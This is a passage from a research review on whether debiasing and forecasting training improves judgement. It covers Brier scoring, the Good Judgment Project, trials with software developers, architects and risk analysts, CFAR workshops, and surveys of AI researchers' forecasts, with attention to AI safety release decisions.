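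### The Brier score

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.49 and 0.81, so the more confident forecast scores worse.

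Exaggerating makes a forecaster's score worse on average. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 0.9 to look decisive, she can expect 0.25.

Some researchers add the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it doesn't happen". This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so a forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores 0.02. The scale then runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

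### An hour of training

The agency that paid for the debiasing games also ran a forecasting tournament among five university groups from 2011 to 2015. One group, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to training or no training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Excluding those who traded in prediction markets, 1,593 people took part in the first year and 943 in the second, many of them returning. All had at least a bachelor's degree. They forecast 199 political and economic outcomes and could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

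The training took about 45 minutes. One version, probability training, taught people to find a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and start from how often the event had happened in it. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources, extend existing trends, and watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. Another version, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures and avoid predicting too much change. In later years, the project combined the two and added lessons on how far to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives.

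The project's researchers later compared trained and untrained people who worked alone and had tried more than 30 questions in a year. The table uses the 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows the effect size implied by the published averages and standard deviations, after allowing for how hard each question was.

| Year and training | Untrained people | Trained people | Brier score, untrained and trained | Improvement | Cohen's d |
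|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42, 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 1, scenario | 152 | 113 | 0.42, 0.38 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2, combined | 194 | 205 | 0.39, 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3, combined | 116 | 97 | 0.34, 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4, combined | 131 | 102 | 0.38, 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

These effects are larger than the average of 0.26 in the education trials, even though the training took under an hour and each tournament year lasted eight to ten months. Working harder does not explain the effects, because in the fourth year the trained people reported spending less time on forecasting than the untrained people (3.7 hours a week compared with 4.1).

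Training affected how many questions people tried in the first year, so leaving out people who tried few could have made the groups less comparable. But Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit when they analysed nearly everyone in the first two years. A bigger limitation is that returning forecasters stayed in the same group, so the four years are not four separate trials. Among newcomers alone, the improvement was 10%, 3% and 7% in years two to four, and none was statistically significant.

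Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into parts and found that training improved both calibration and resolution. Calibration measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and people can improve it just by stating less extreme probabilities. Fischhoff and his colleagues suspected that earlier courses had taught people only to do that. Resolution measures how well people separate events that will happen from events that won't. Stating less extreme probabilities doesn't improve resolution, so the training Mellers and colleagues tested seems to have taught people something more.

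It's less clear which lesson helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used in their forecasts, and those who cited reference classes were more accurate than those who cited nothing. But people who take the trouble to look up similar cases may be better forecasters anyway.

Even good forecasters do badly on some questions. One question in 2011 was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with past cases, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

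### Teams and practice

Teams helped more than training did. The project randomly assigned some people to teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online. These are the second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training improved scores by 0.03 or 0.04, and working in teams improved them by 0.07 or 0.08. However, team members had also learned how to set high standards of evidence and offer constructive criticism. An AI company that put its researchers in teams without teaching them these skills might not see the same benefit.

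The project also put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, whom it called superforecasters, into five elite teams. They scored 0.19 on the same measure. Because the project chose them for their past performance, their lead doesn't show how much the elite teams helped. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the tournament's best forecasters were more open-minded, better at inductive reasoning, and inclined to see forecasting as a skill that takes sustained effort. An hour's training is unlikely to give people these qualities.

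The evidence on practice is weaker because nobody assigned people to practise. People who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate, but they may have been more motivated, and their later forecasts could draw on more recent news. People who had taken part in an earlier year had no reliable advantage. The benefit of training remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for when people forecast and how often they updated.

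### From tournament questions to safety decisions

Few safety decisions are made under the conditions these forecasters had. The forecasters had volunteered and taken about two hours of tests to join. They knew they were being scored, and could compare their scores with those of the top 10% on a leaderboard. The questions were clearly worded, and most had an answer within months.

The AI researcher could still turn part of her decision into a forecast, such as the probability that an outside team, given 60 days, will find that the model helps with more than 5% of requests like those in her fifth set. But "safe enough to release" has no agreed test or closing date, and if she delays the release, she may never learn what it would have led to. The tournament is good evidence that training can improve judgements about real events, but the forecasters didn't have to act on their estimates, so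 it didn't test whether training also improves decisions.

### Less bias or less random error

Forecasters' scores can improve without a reduction in bias. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters estimate the probability that both land heads, which is 0.25 before the first toss. The scores below are derived from the paper's examples and use the 0-to-1 scale.

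| What the forecaster does | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the coin is fair and nothing else | Always 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Hears the result of the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |

The forecaster who thinks a coin is lopsided is biased because her forecasts are too high on average. The forecaster misled by an unrelated toss is not biased in this sense, since her forecasts average 0.25. She still has the worst score because her forecasts vary with that toss. This random error is called noise. If she learned to ignore irrelevant tosses, her score would improve from 0.250 to 0.188 with no change in bias.

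If p is how often the event happens, the average score is:

average Brier score = p(1 − p) + bias² + noise − information

Bias is the average forecast minus p. Information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Noise is the variance of the forecasts minus information. For the forecaster misled by the unrelated toss, this gives 0.1875 + 0 + 0.0625 − 0 = 0.25.

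Satopää and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this idea to tournament forecasts made 30 days before a question closed. They estimated that, for people who worked alone, training cut the Brier score by 6.2% by reducing noise and by 0.8% by reducing bias, and added no information. The small effect on bias was a surprise because the training was designed to reduce bias. Teamwork reduced bias more clearly, which cut the score by 3.7% among untrained people and 6.0% among trained people.

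However, "bias" in their model means only that a group's forecasts are too high or too low overall. In the tournament, most groups overestimated the chance of change. The model counts overconfidence as noise, because the errors cancel out. For example, someone who says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% for events that happen 20% of the time, is overconfident, but her forecasts are not too high or too low overall. The errors of two colleagues who lean in opposite directions also cancel out. Mellers and colleagues found less overconfidence among trained forecasters, so the training probably did reduce one cognitive bias. But the improvement in Brier scores doesn't show by how much, because some of it could have come from people becoming more consistent.

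Consistency between forecasters is valuable in its own right. If one researcher on a safety team would put the chance that a set of test results reveals a real fault at 20%, and another would put it at 60%, the release decision may depend on which of them is on duty. Training could bring their estimates closer together even if both remained too low.

### How AI experts' forecasts have fared

AI experts also make forecasts that researchers can score, but nobody has used them to test training. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*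 concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The hard set had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. This horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median forecast therefore looks too low, though it could still prove correct.

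Older forecasts show a similar pattern. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four results was an AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Experts gave it 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, which as yes-or-no forecasts would score 0.84 and 0.95 on the 0-to-1 scale.

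Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The Good Judgment Project's warning against predicting too much change suited questions on which change was rare, but repeating it in a new course could make forecasts of AI progress worse.

Forecasting errors shared by a whole panel are weak evidence of bias in any one member. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament weren't independent, because one advance in training methods can raise scores on several tests at once. The experts' four misses may therefore amount to little more than one surprise. If the results had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have given all four together a chance of about one in 500. The experts had also seen much the same published results, and they could have reasoned well from that evidence and still been wrong.

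The median also does not show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. Taking a median or average removes much of the variation between people but leaves the errors that everyone shares. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) similarly found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

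The repeated misses are therefore a reason to suspect that AI experts as a group expect too little progress, and a safety team could allow for that when deciding how capable a model to prepare its tests for. They don't show that a particular researcher on the team is biased, since her own forecasts may have been well above the median. Finding out whether she is would require scoring her forecasts on many questions, including some where AI progress was slower than people expected.

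## Trials with software professionals and national risk analysts

Among the groups with experimental results on debiasing training, software developers, software architects and government risk analysts are the most similar to AI researchers. Their work involves judging technical systems or rare dangers, and they often don't find out whether their judgments were right. Researchers have run only a few trials with them.

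### Anchoring in developers' estimates

Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, studied 410 developers from 15 companies in seven countries. They asked each developer one of two questions, chosen at random: whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, or whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated how many lines per hour they had written.

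Just before answering, 118 of the developers had attended a two- to three-hour workshop on cognitive bias and estimation. It covered anchoring, overconfidence and other biases, and included an example task with personal feedback. The other 292 had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment without a workshop.

The table shows average estimates in lines per hour, after trimming the highest and lowest 20% of answers. It covers 272 developers, because Shepperd and colleagues left out three countries where estimates were unusually high or low.

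| Question asked first | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 lines per hour? | 86 | 31 |
| More than 1 line per hour? | 13 | 10 |
| Gap between the two groups | 73 | 21 |

The gap, which measures anchoring, was about 70% smaller among developers who had attended the workshop. The published figures imply a smaller reduction in standard deviations, from about 1.7 to 1.2, because the workshop group's estimates were also much less spread out. Shepperd and colleagues give the workshop an effect size of 0.72, but they calculated it by comparing all the estimates made with and without the workshop, so it measures how much lower the estimates were after the workshop, not how much less anchored they were.

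The difference matters because nearly all the change came from the high number. If the question about 1 line had pulled estimates down, developers who resisted it should have given estimates above 13, but the workshop group's average was 10. The workshop also covered over-optimism, so it may have made developers more modest about their output. Modesty alone doesn't explain the result well, since estimates were 64% lower after the high number and only 22% lower after the low one. Shepperd and colleagues suggest that the low number may have distorted estimates less because nobody can write fewer than zero lines. Nobody knows the developers' true productivity, so the study can't show which explanation is right. The AI researcher who started from an early result of 1% needs to move her estimate up, and the trial provides no evidence that a workshop would help her.

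The workshop's effect is also uncertain because the researchers did not assign developers to it at random. All the developers from New Zealand attended and none from Romania did, and developers in different countries may estimate differently for other reasons. The workshop group answered straight after a lesson on anchoring, and Shepperd and colleagues accept that the effect may have been temporary.

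An earlier study of engineering students was less encouraging about anchoring. Welsh, Begg and Bratvold (2007), in *Efficacy of Bias Awareness in Debiasing Oil and Gas Judgments*, gave 51 final-year petroleum engineering students three hours of lectures on biases and how to counter them. Before and after the lectures, the students saw a number that was either half or one and a half times the world's proved oil reserves, then estimated those reserves. The lectures did not reduce anchoring. The students had been taught to move their estimates further from the number they had seen, which helps only people who have some idea of the true figure. Students who stayed close to the number were more accurate, because it was never more than 50% out, while some students' own guesses were far too high.

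Overconfidence did fall. The students answered ten questions about the oil industry, each with a range they were 80% sure contained the right answer. About eight of the ten ranges should have contained the right answer, but on average 2.6 did before the lectures and 4.7 did afterwards. The lecturers had told the students to widen their ranges, so the students may have learned little beyond that. The study also had no control group.

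### Counting biases in design discussions

Software architects decide what parts a system will have and how those parts will work together. These decisions rarely have a single right answer, so researchers cannot score them the way they score the four-card task. Klara Borowa, a software engineering researcher in Warsaw, and her colleagues instead recorded people discussing their designs and counted the biased statements.

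In *Debiasing architectural decision-making*, Borowa, Jarek and colleagues (2022) tested a one-hour workshop on 44 master's students in 12 teams. Each team designed a system for an hour, attended the workshop, and then designed a different system for another hour. The workshop taught one technique for each of three biases. To counter anchoring, whoever proposed a solution had to name one of its disadvantages. To counter confirmation bias, one member listened for unjustified dismissals of new ideas, such as "We already decided that." To counter optimism bias, which is overestimating the chance that things will go well, the team had to name the risks of its decisions.

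Two researchers read each transcript separately, marked the arguments for and against each solution as biased or sound, and then discussed their markings until they agreed. For example, recommending a piece of software without giving a reason or mentioning an alternative would count as anchoring.

The number of biases hardly changed, from 558 before the workshop to 552 after it. But the students gave many more sound arguments, so the biased share of their statements fell from 54% to 36%. This fall is weaker evidence of better judgement than it looks, because students were told in the workshop to mention disadvantages and risks. Doing so would usually add a sound argument to the transcript, which could lower the biased share even if the students were as biased as before.

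There was no control group, so practice could also have helped. Borowa and colleagues noticed that the team that made the worst decisions in the first task improved most, while the team that made the best decisions improved least. They suggested that the workshop may do more for people who are initially more biased. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the workshop had no effect.

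### Architects and their own systems

Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025), in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, improved the design by adding an untrained group. They recruited 16 students and 20 practitioners in 18 pairs and held a separate session for each pair. Both members of each pair had worked on the same system, a university project for the students and a commercial product or service for the practitioners.

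Both members of each pair first described the system to a researcher. One of them, chosen at random, then attended a one-hour workshop while the other took a break. After time to eat, each spent up to half an hour alone, thinking aloud while suggesting improvements to the system. The workshop resembled the earlier one, except that people learned to list several possible solutions instead of monitoring a discussion for dismissals. In the main experiment, the person who coded the transcripts did not know which member of a pair had attended, although some attendees may have been identifiable from their habit of listing risks and drawbacks.

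The first two pairs were a pilot, so the results come from 16 pairs. The table shows the average number of biases per person.

| Bias | Untrained | Trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Optimism bias | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Confirmation bias | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| All three | 10.5 | 6.3 | 0.01 |

The trained member showed fewer biases in 12 pairs, more in two and the same number in two. Borowa and colleagues report the reductions in anchoring and optimism bias as statistically significant, but they used one-sided tests, which only detect a change in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for each. The reduction in all three biases combined would still be significant, at about 0.02.

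The sample is so small that one pair can change the results. Two architects at a retail company account for 34 of the overall reduction of 67 biases, because the untrained one showed 50 and the trained one 16. Without them, the average reduction drops from 4.2 biases per person to 2.2, and confirmation bias is slightly more common among trained people (33 instances) than untrained people (31). The opposite happened with two developers at a marketing company, where the trained one showed 23 biases and the untrained one 6. Without either pair, confirmation bias is again less common among trained people (22 instances) than untrained people (30). The study therefore shows very little about whether the workshop affects confirmation bias.

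Borowa and colleagues suggest that the trained marketing developer showed more biases than a colleague because the developer tried to discuss too many decisions, 19 compared with the colleague's 9. That can't be the whole explanation if each decision carries a similar risk of bias, since the trained developer also showed more biases per decision. The researchers also recommend warning unusually confident people that they may be more prone to bias. One of their examples is a company's chief technology officer, who seemed to find the workshop trivial and used its techniques less than his untrained colleague did. But he showed only 6 biases, compared with the colleague's 21, so he is a poor example of confidence making training less effective.

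The untrained members had a break during the workshop, so the benefit may not have come from learning about bias. The workshop included a practice design task, and an hour of practice might have improved people's arguments by itself. Researchers can also judge bias only from what people say, so an architect who compared three databases years ago and now recommends one without comment may count as anchored. The workshop taught people to mention alternatives and drawbacks, so it could have changed how they explained their choices more than how they made them. Neither study reports whether the designs were better.

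### Risk analysts at a conference

Heerma van Voss and colleagues trained people whose work is closer to AI safety research. Their 71 analysts had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment, which estimates how likely various disasters are and how much damage they would do. The researchers tested them at a conference in 2022 and compared them with 118 master's students on courses related to risk. Only 56 analysts had usable results from both tests, partly because several could attend only one session. They were still more than half of the country's national risk analysts.

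In about 40 minutes of training, participants heard a scripted 15-minute lecture on cognitive biases and did a group exercise called Carter Racing, a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Other researchers have used the same case as a hidden test. Before and after, participants answered the cause-finding and rule-testing questions described earlier, some on everyday matters and some on national risks.

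Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups. The published statistics imply an improvement of a little over a third of a standard deviation, close to the 0.38 that Morewedge and colleagues found for their video immediately after viewing. Analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35% of each type of question, and students to at least 45%.

Practice may have produced some or all of the improvement, because there was no untrained group and the second test came straight after the training. People's scores on the everyday questions correlated at only 0.19 with their scores on the risk questions. The low reliability of the risk questions (0.52 and 0.67) would account for some of that, but the weak correlation also suggests that avoiding confirmation bias in one kind of problem only weakly predicts avoiding it in another.

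The bias blind spot shrank as well, but people whose blind spot shrank more did not tend to show a larger fall in confirmation bias. The correlation between the two changes was below 0.1 in both groups. The tests were too imprecise to rule out a weak link.

### The trials compared

There appear to be no other trials of debiasing training from 2025 or 2026 with engineers, data scientists or working scientists. The table includes the petroleum students because they are the nearest available group of engineers.

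| Study | Participants | Training | Comparison | Outcome measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh and colleagues, 2007 | 51 engineering students | 3 hours of lectures | Same people before training | Estimates and ranges for oil industry figures | Less overconfidence, no clear change in anchoring | No control group |
| Shepperd and colleagues, 2018 | 410 developers, 118 of them trained | Workshop of 2 to 3 hours | Developers from an earlier experiment | Gap between estimates after a high and a low number | Gap of 21 lines per hour instead of 73 | Workshop not assigned at random |
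| Borowa and colleagues, 2022 | 44 students in 12 teams | 1-hour workshop | Same teams before training | Biased statements in design discussions | Same number of biases, more sound arguments | No control group, and a different task each time |
| Borowa and colleagues, 2025 | 16 students and 20 practitioners | 1-hour workshop | Untrained colleague, chosen at random | Biased statements while thinking aloud | 6.3 biases per person instead of 10.5 | Only 16 pairs analysed, and untrained people just had a break |
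| Heerma van Voss and colleagues, 2025 | 71 risk analysts and 118 students | About 40 minutes | Same people before training | Written problems | Less confirmation bias in both groups | No untrained group, and an immediate second test |

### Whether professional experience lowers bias

These studies disagree about whether experienced professionals are less biased than students. Among people who had not attended the workshop, Borowa and colleagues counted an average of 15.8 biases for practitioners and 5.3 for students, and concluded that practitioners are more prone to bias. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found less confirmation bias in analysts than in students, even before training. Welsh and colleagues report that, on average, 4.2 of the ten ranges given by a sample of oil and gas staff contained the right answer, compared with 2.6 for students before training. After three hours of lectures,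 the students scored 4.7.

Much of the difference between practitioners and students in the workshop study is due to practitioners talking more. The table below totals the published results for the untrained members of the 16 pairs.

| | Practitioners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 8 |
| Biases counted | 126 | 42 |
| Arguments for or against a solution | 188 | 65 |
| Biased arguments | 94 | 30 |
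| Biased share | 50% | 46% |

Practitioners showed three times as many biases as students but also made almost three times as many arguments, so the biased share was nearly the same. The claim that the workshop helped practitioners more also relies on totals. Trained practitioners showed 48 fewer biases than untrained ones, and trained students showed 19 fewer, but the reduction was 38% for practitioners and 45% for students. The study therefore gives no good reason to think experience makes architects more biased, although it doesn't show that experience protects them either.

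Borowa and colleagues suspect that practitioners were more biased because they were attached to their systems. Students can criticise a finished university project freely, whereas practitioners may have spent years on a product and have customers to lose. As evidence, the researchers point out that practitioners often argued for their own choices and that confirmation bias did not fall significantly. But they also suggest that practitioners argue more because their jobs have given them practice at it, which would explain the arguing without any attachment. The lack of a significant fall in confirmation bias could easily be due to the small number of pairs.

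The two least experienced untrained practitioners showed only 4 and 6 biases, about as many as the average student, although they too were discussing systems from their jobs. If working on a live system were enough to create a strong attachment, they should have shown more. They also made only 5 and 10 arguments, and 60% of each person's arguments were biased. This is consistent with the bias count depending largely on how much people talk, but two people are too few to establish that.

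Habit is another possible explanation. Borowa and colleagues cite a study by Calikli and Bener in which active software testers were more prone to confirmation bias than former testers or trained students. Calikli and Bener attributed the difference to routine work. Someone who has approached problems in the same way for years may stop looking for alternatives, whether or not they built the system. A company could deal with attachment by having someone else review the system, but a reviewer with the same habits might miss the same faults.

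Age and work experience could also explain the risk analysts' advantage over students. The analysts were 43 years old on average and had 19 years of work experience, while the students were 23 and had one year. The difference remained after Heerma van Voss and colleagues adjusted for age, education, English and previous knowledge of biases. However, few students could have been similar to the analysts in age or experience, so statistical adjustment cannot isolate the effects of these factors well. The government ministry that selected the analysts for the risk assessment may also have chosen people who already reasoned carefully.

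The advantage was about the same on everyday questions as on questions about national risks. If it had come from experience of assessing risks, it should have been larger on the national risk questions. Heerma van Voss and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise reduces bias more broadly than psychologists had thought. Selection seems at least as likely an explanation, because a careful reasoner would do well on both kinds of question regardless of experience.

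Greater awareness of bias across a profession may not help much either. *What have we learned?* followed tests of oil and gas staff over the decade from 2005 and found that their biases had stayed about as strong. This result describes the industry as a whole, so individual engineers could still have improved with experience.

The tasks also differed. The analysts answered questions that had right answers, about situations they had no stake in, while the architects proposed changes to systems they had helped to build. Experience could make people better at answering such questions without making them less biased about their own systems. Researchers could test this by asking experienced architects to review both their own system and a similar one from another company, then comparing the share of biased arguments in each review. Until someone does, the analysts' results are weak grounds for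 expecting an experienced AI researcher to judge her own team's safeguards with less bias than a newcomer would.

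## What is known about AI researchers

Searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no controlled trial of debiasing, structured reflection or mindfulness training with AI researchers or safety staff. The searches did not cover medical databases or trial registries, so a small trial could exist elsewhere. Borowa and colleagues ran the nearest debiasing experiment, with software architects, and recommend following people for longer in a real workplace. *MBSR at Work* (2025) is the nearest work on mindfulness, and it covers the views of an instructor and software developers on mindfulness-based stress reduction. It cites a series of experiments on mindfulness and conceptual modelling, a part of software design, but someone could get better at modelling without becoming less biased.

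Some AI researchers have nevertheless had training in clear thinking, most of it from one organisation in California.

### Workshops for AI researchers

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recommended a grant of $111,757 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. According to *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016), CFAR planned to hold a workshop in 2016 to teach 45 promising AI students and postdoctoral researchers the thinking skills most relevant to keeping advanced AI in line with human values. It would then stay in touch with them so that they could spread those skills to colleagues.

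CFAR held a week-long workshop for AI researchers in Oakland that summer. This may have been the workshop in the plan, although it had about 30 participants instead of the planned 45. One participant, Aslanides, recalls in *Bay Area II* that people came from Google Brain, university AI laboratories and institutes that study AI risk. His account leaves out the rationality techniques but describes two betting games.

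In one of the games, players bet on whether a statement would turn out true. Each player in turn moved the group's current probability up or down, and scored points for moving it towards the truth:

score = 100 × log₂(new probability of what happened / previous probability of what happened)

Suppose the probability is 50% and a player raises it to 80%. She gains 68 points if the statement is true and loses 132 if it is false. If she believes the chance is 80%, she can expect to gain 28 points on average. If she believes 80% but says 95% to look decisive, she can expect to gain only 8.

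Like the Brier score, this rewards people for stating what they believe. It also gives them feedback, which seems to reduce overconfidence. But most of the statements were about the players themselves, such as whether a randomly chosen participant would do something when asked. A researcher could become good at predicting what other participants will do and still be overconfident about whether her tests have found a model's faults.

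In its impact report, CFAR (2017) says that the workshop was mainly intended to help machine learning researchers reason more thoughtfully and carefully about the effects of AI. CFAR found it difficult to assess how well the workshop had done this.

CFAR also helped run a 16-day summer programme in June 2016 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the 14 attendees ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and began with a four-day CFAR retreat. MIRI notes that such programmes had helped it find people to hire, but this does not measure anyone's judgement.

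### What CFAR measured

CFAR tried harder than most training organisations to find out whether its workshops worked, but its studies provide little evidence about bias. In 2012 it ran a small randomised trial with members of the public, not AI researchers, admitting 15 applicants to early workshops and keeping 17 as a control group. A year later, it found no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise. Before the workshops, staff had also interviewed applicants and scored the quality of their reasoning, which was the trial's closest measure of sound judgement. The scoring proved unreliable, so they did not repeat the interviews afterwards.

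A larger study had no control group. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* describes surveys of people who attended CFAR's four-day workshops in 2014 and early 2015. Of the 196 people who answered a survey before their workshop, 135 answered another about a year later. CFAR decided against random admission because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep some of them out for a year.

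Participants reported many improvements, including greater satisfaction with their work (d = 0.36) and better project planning (d = 0.45). Keys accepts that some of this could come from people giving the answers they had learned to see as desirable. He also checked whether people might have been improving steadily anyway, by comparing those who answered the second survey after six months with those who answered it after a year and a half. The group with the longer gap had not improved more. This is evidence against steady improvement, but it does not address whether people had changed what they thought they should say.

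The survey also gave participants problems to solve that tested for four kinds of bias or reasoning error. Half the participants got each problem before the workshop and the other half got it afterwards, so nobody saw the same problem twice. Participants showed no statistically significant overconfidence, anchoring or framing bias at either time, so these tests could not have detected a reduction. Perhaps people who sign up for such workshops are unusually careful, but the groups were also small, so a real bias could have been missed.

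The fourth problem worked better. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Many people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got this right, compared with 43% afterwards. That difference (d = 0.19) could easily be due to chance. CFAR would have needed over 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and it had about 60.

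The study found clear improvements only in what people said about themselves, not in how they did on problems with correct answers. This doesn't show that the workshops failed to reduce bias.

In May 2016, CFAR began surveying its alumni about what they had gone on to do. By June 2017, it counted 159 of its 894 alumni as having a higher expected impact on the world because of CFAR. They had to be on a high-impact path that was substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change. CFAR estimated that its AI-focused programmes increased a participant's impact about 3.3 times as much as its ordinary workshops did.

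These figures are weak evidence even about careers. Roughly half the alumni did not answer the survey, and CFAR's own staff judged the answers. The staff also interviewed some of the alumni they considered most successful and asked them what they would have been doing without CFAR. METR's software developers got the same kind of comparison wrong when they estimated their own working speed. All 12 interviewed alumni who worked directly on AI safety knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them.

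The bigger problem for the question of bias is that CFAR's count could include someone who left a university for a job in AI safety, whether the workshop had improved her judgement or simply persuaded her.

### Whether researchers need such training

The grant proposal argued that research had shown that even very intelligent people have biases, and that these were especially likely to affect their judgement about AI. It also argued that leading figures in the field had found studying and practising against biases crucial to their progress. The second argument is testimony from people who had chosen this kind of study and believed in it. The first is stronger, although it moves quickly from a finding about people in general to a claim about a particular kind of decision.

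Supporters of the training have filled that gap with a plausible story. A researcher who accepted that advanced AI was dangerous might have to accept that her own work was too. Dismissing the danger would be more comfortable, and training might help her notice that she was doing so.

Critics in online discussions of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) argued that nobody had shown that the researchers who matter for AI safety had biases that affected their safety work. A brilliant engineer can hold foolish opinions about politics without making worse decisions about software. The critics also pointed out that bias could just as easily lead a safety researcher to exaggerate the danger of AI, because her career would lose its purpose without it.

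The critics were right that the evidence was missing, and most of it still is. AI researchers are unlikely to be free of bias, given how readily it appears in developers, doctors and risk analysts, but nobody knows how much their biases matter compared with, say, a lack of good tests. The reversed story also shows how a course could be misjudged, since researchers who come out of it more worried about AI may simply have adopted their teachers' opinions. A fair test would therefore include some cases in which the evidence points to danger and others in which it points to safety.

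### How survey wording changes forecasts

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts provide better evidence that AI researchers can be inconsistent. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked large numbers of them about the future of AI, randomly assigning respondents different versions of some questions. If two versions mean the same thing, the respondents who get one should give similar answers to those who get the other, just as the two groups in the wheel of fortune experiment should have given similar estimates.

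*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of that by 2116.

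Respondents may have understood the two questions differently, which could explain the 69-year gap. The answers seem contradictory because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. But someone asked about tasks may think of writing code or folding clothes, while someone asked about occupations may think of priests, judges and football players, roles in which people want a human being. Respondents asked about occupations may also estimate when firms and governments will let machines take over, although the question asks only when machines could. That would be a misreading of the question, but not necessarily a bias.

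Researchers' forecasts also vary with how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that some researchers get a "fixed-probabilities" version, which asks for the year by which an event has, for example, a 50% chance of happening. Others get a "fixed-years" version, which gives a year and asks for the chance that the event will happen by then. Both versions ask for the same forecast, so a group that names 2047 as the 50% year should give a chance of about 50% when asked about 2047. In the 2016 survey, researchers tended to give later forecasts when the questions fixed the years. A difference between tasks and occupations can't explain this gap, which departs from the clear standard that the same belief should produce the same forecast.

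This finding is modest because the results cannot show whose answers were biased or which version gives the better forecast. A quick answer about a distant year, with nothing at stake, is also very different from a decision that a team has worked towards for months.

AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The survey's forecasts date from 2024, so they don't reflect what researchers have learned from the two years of rapid progress since.

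### Practitioners on their own biases

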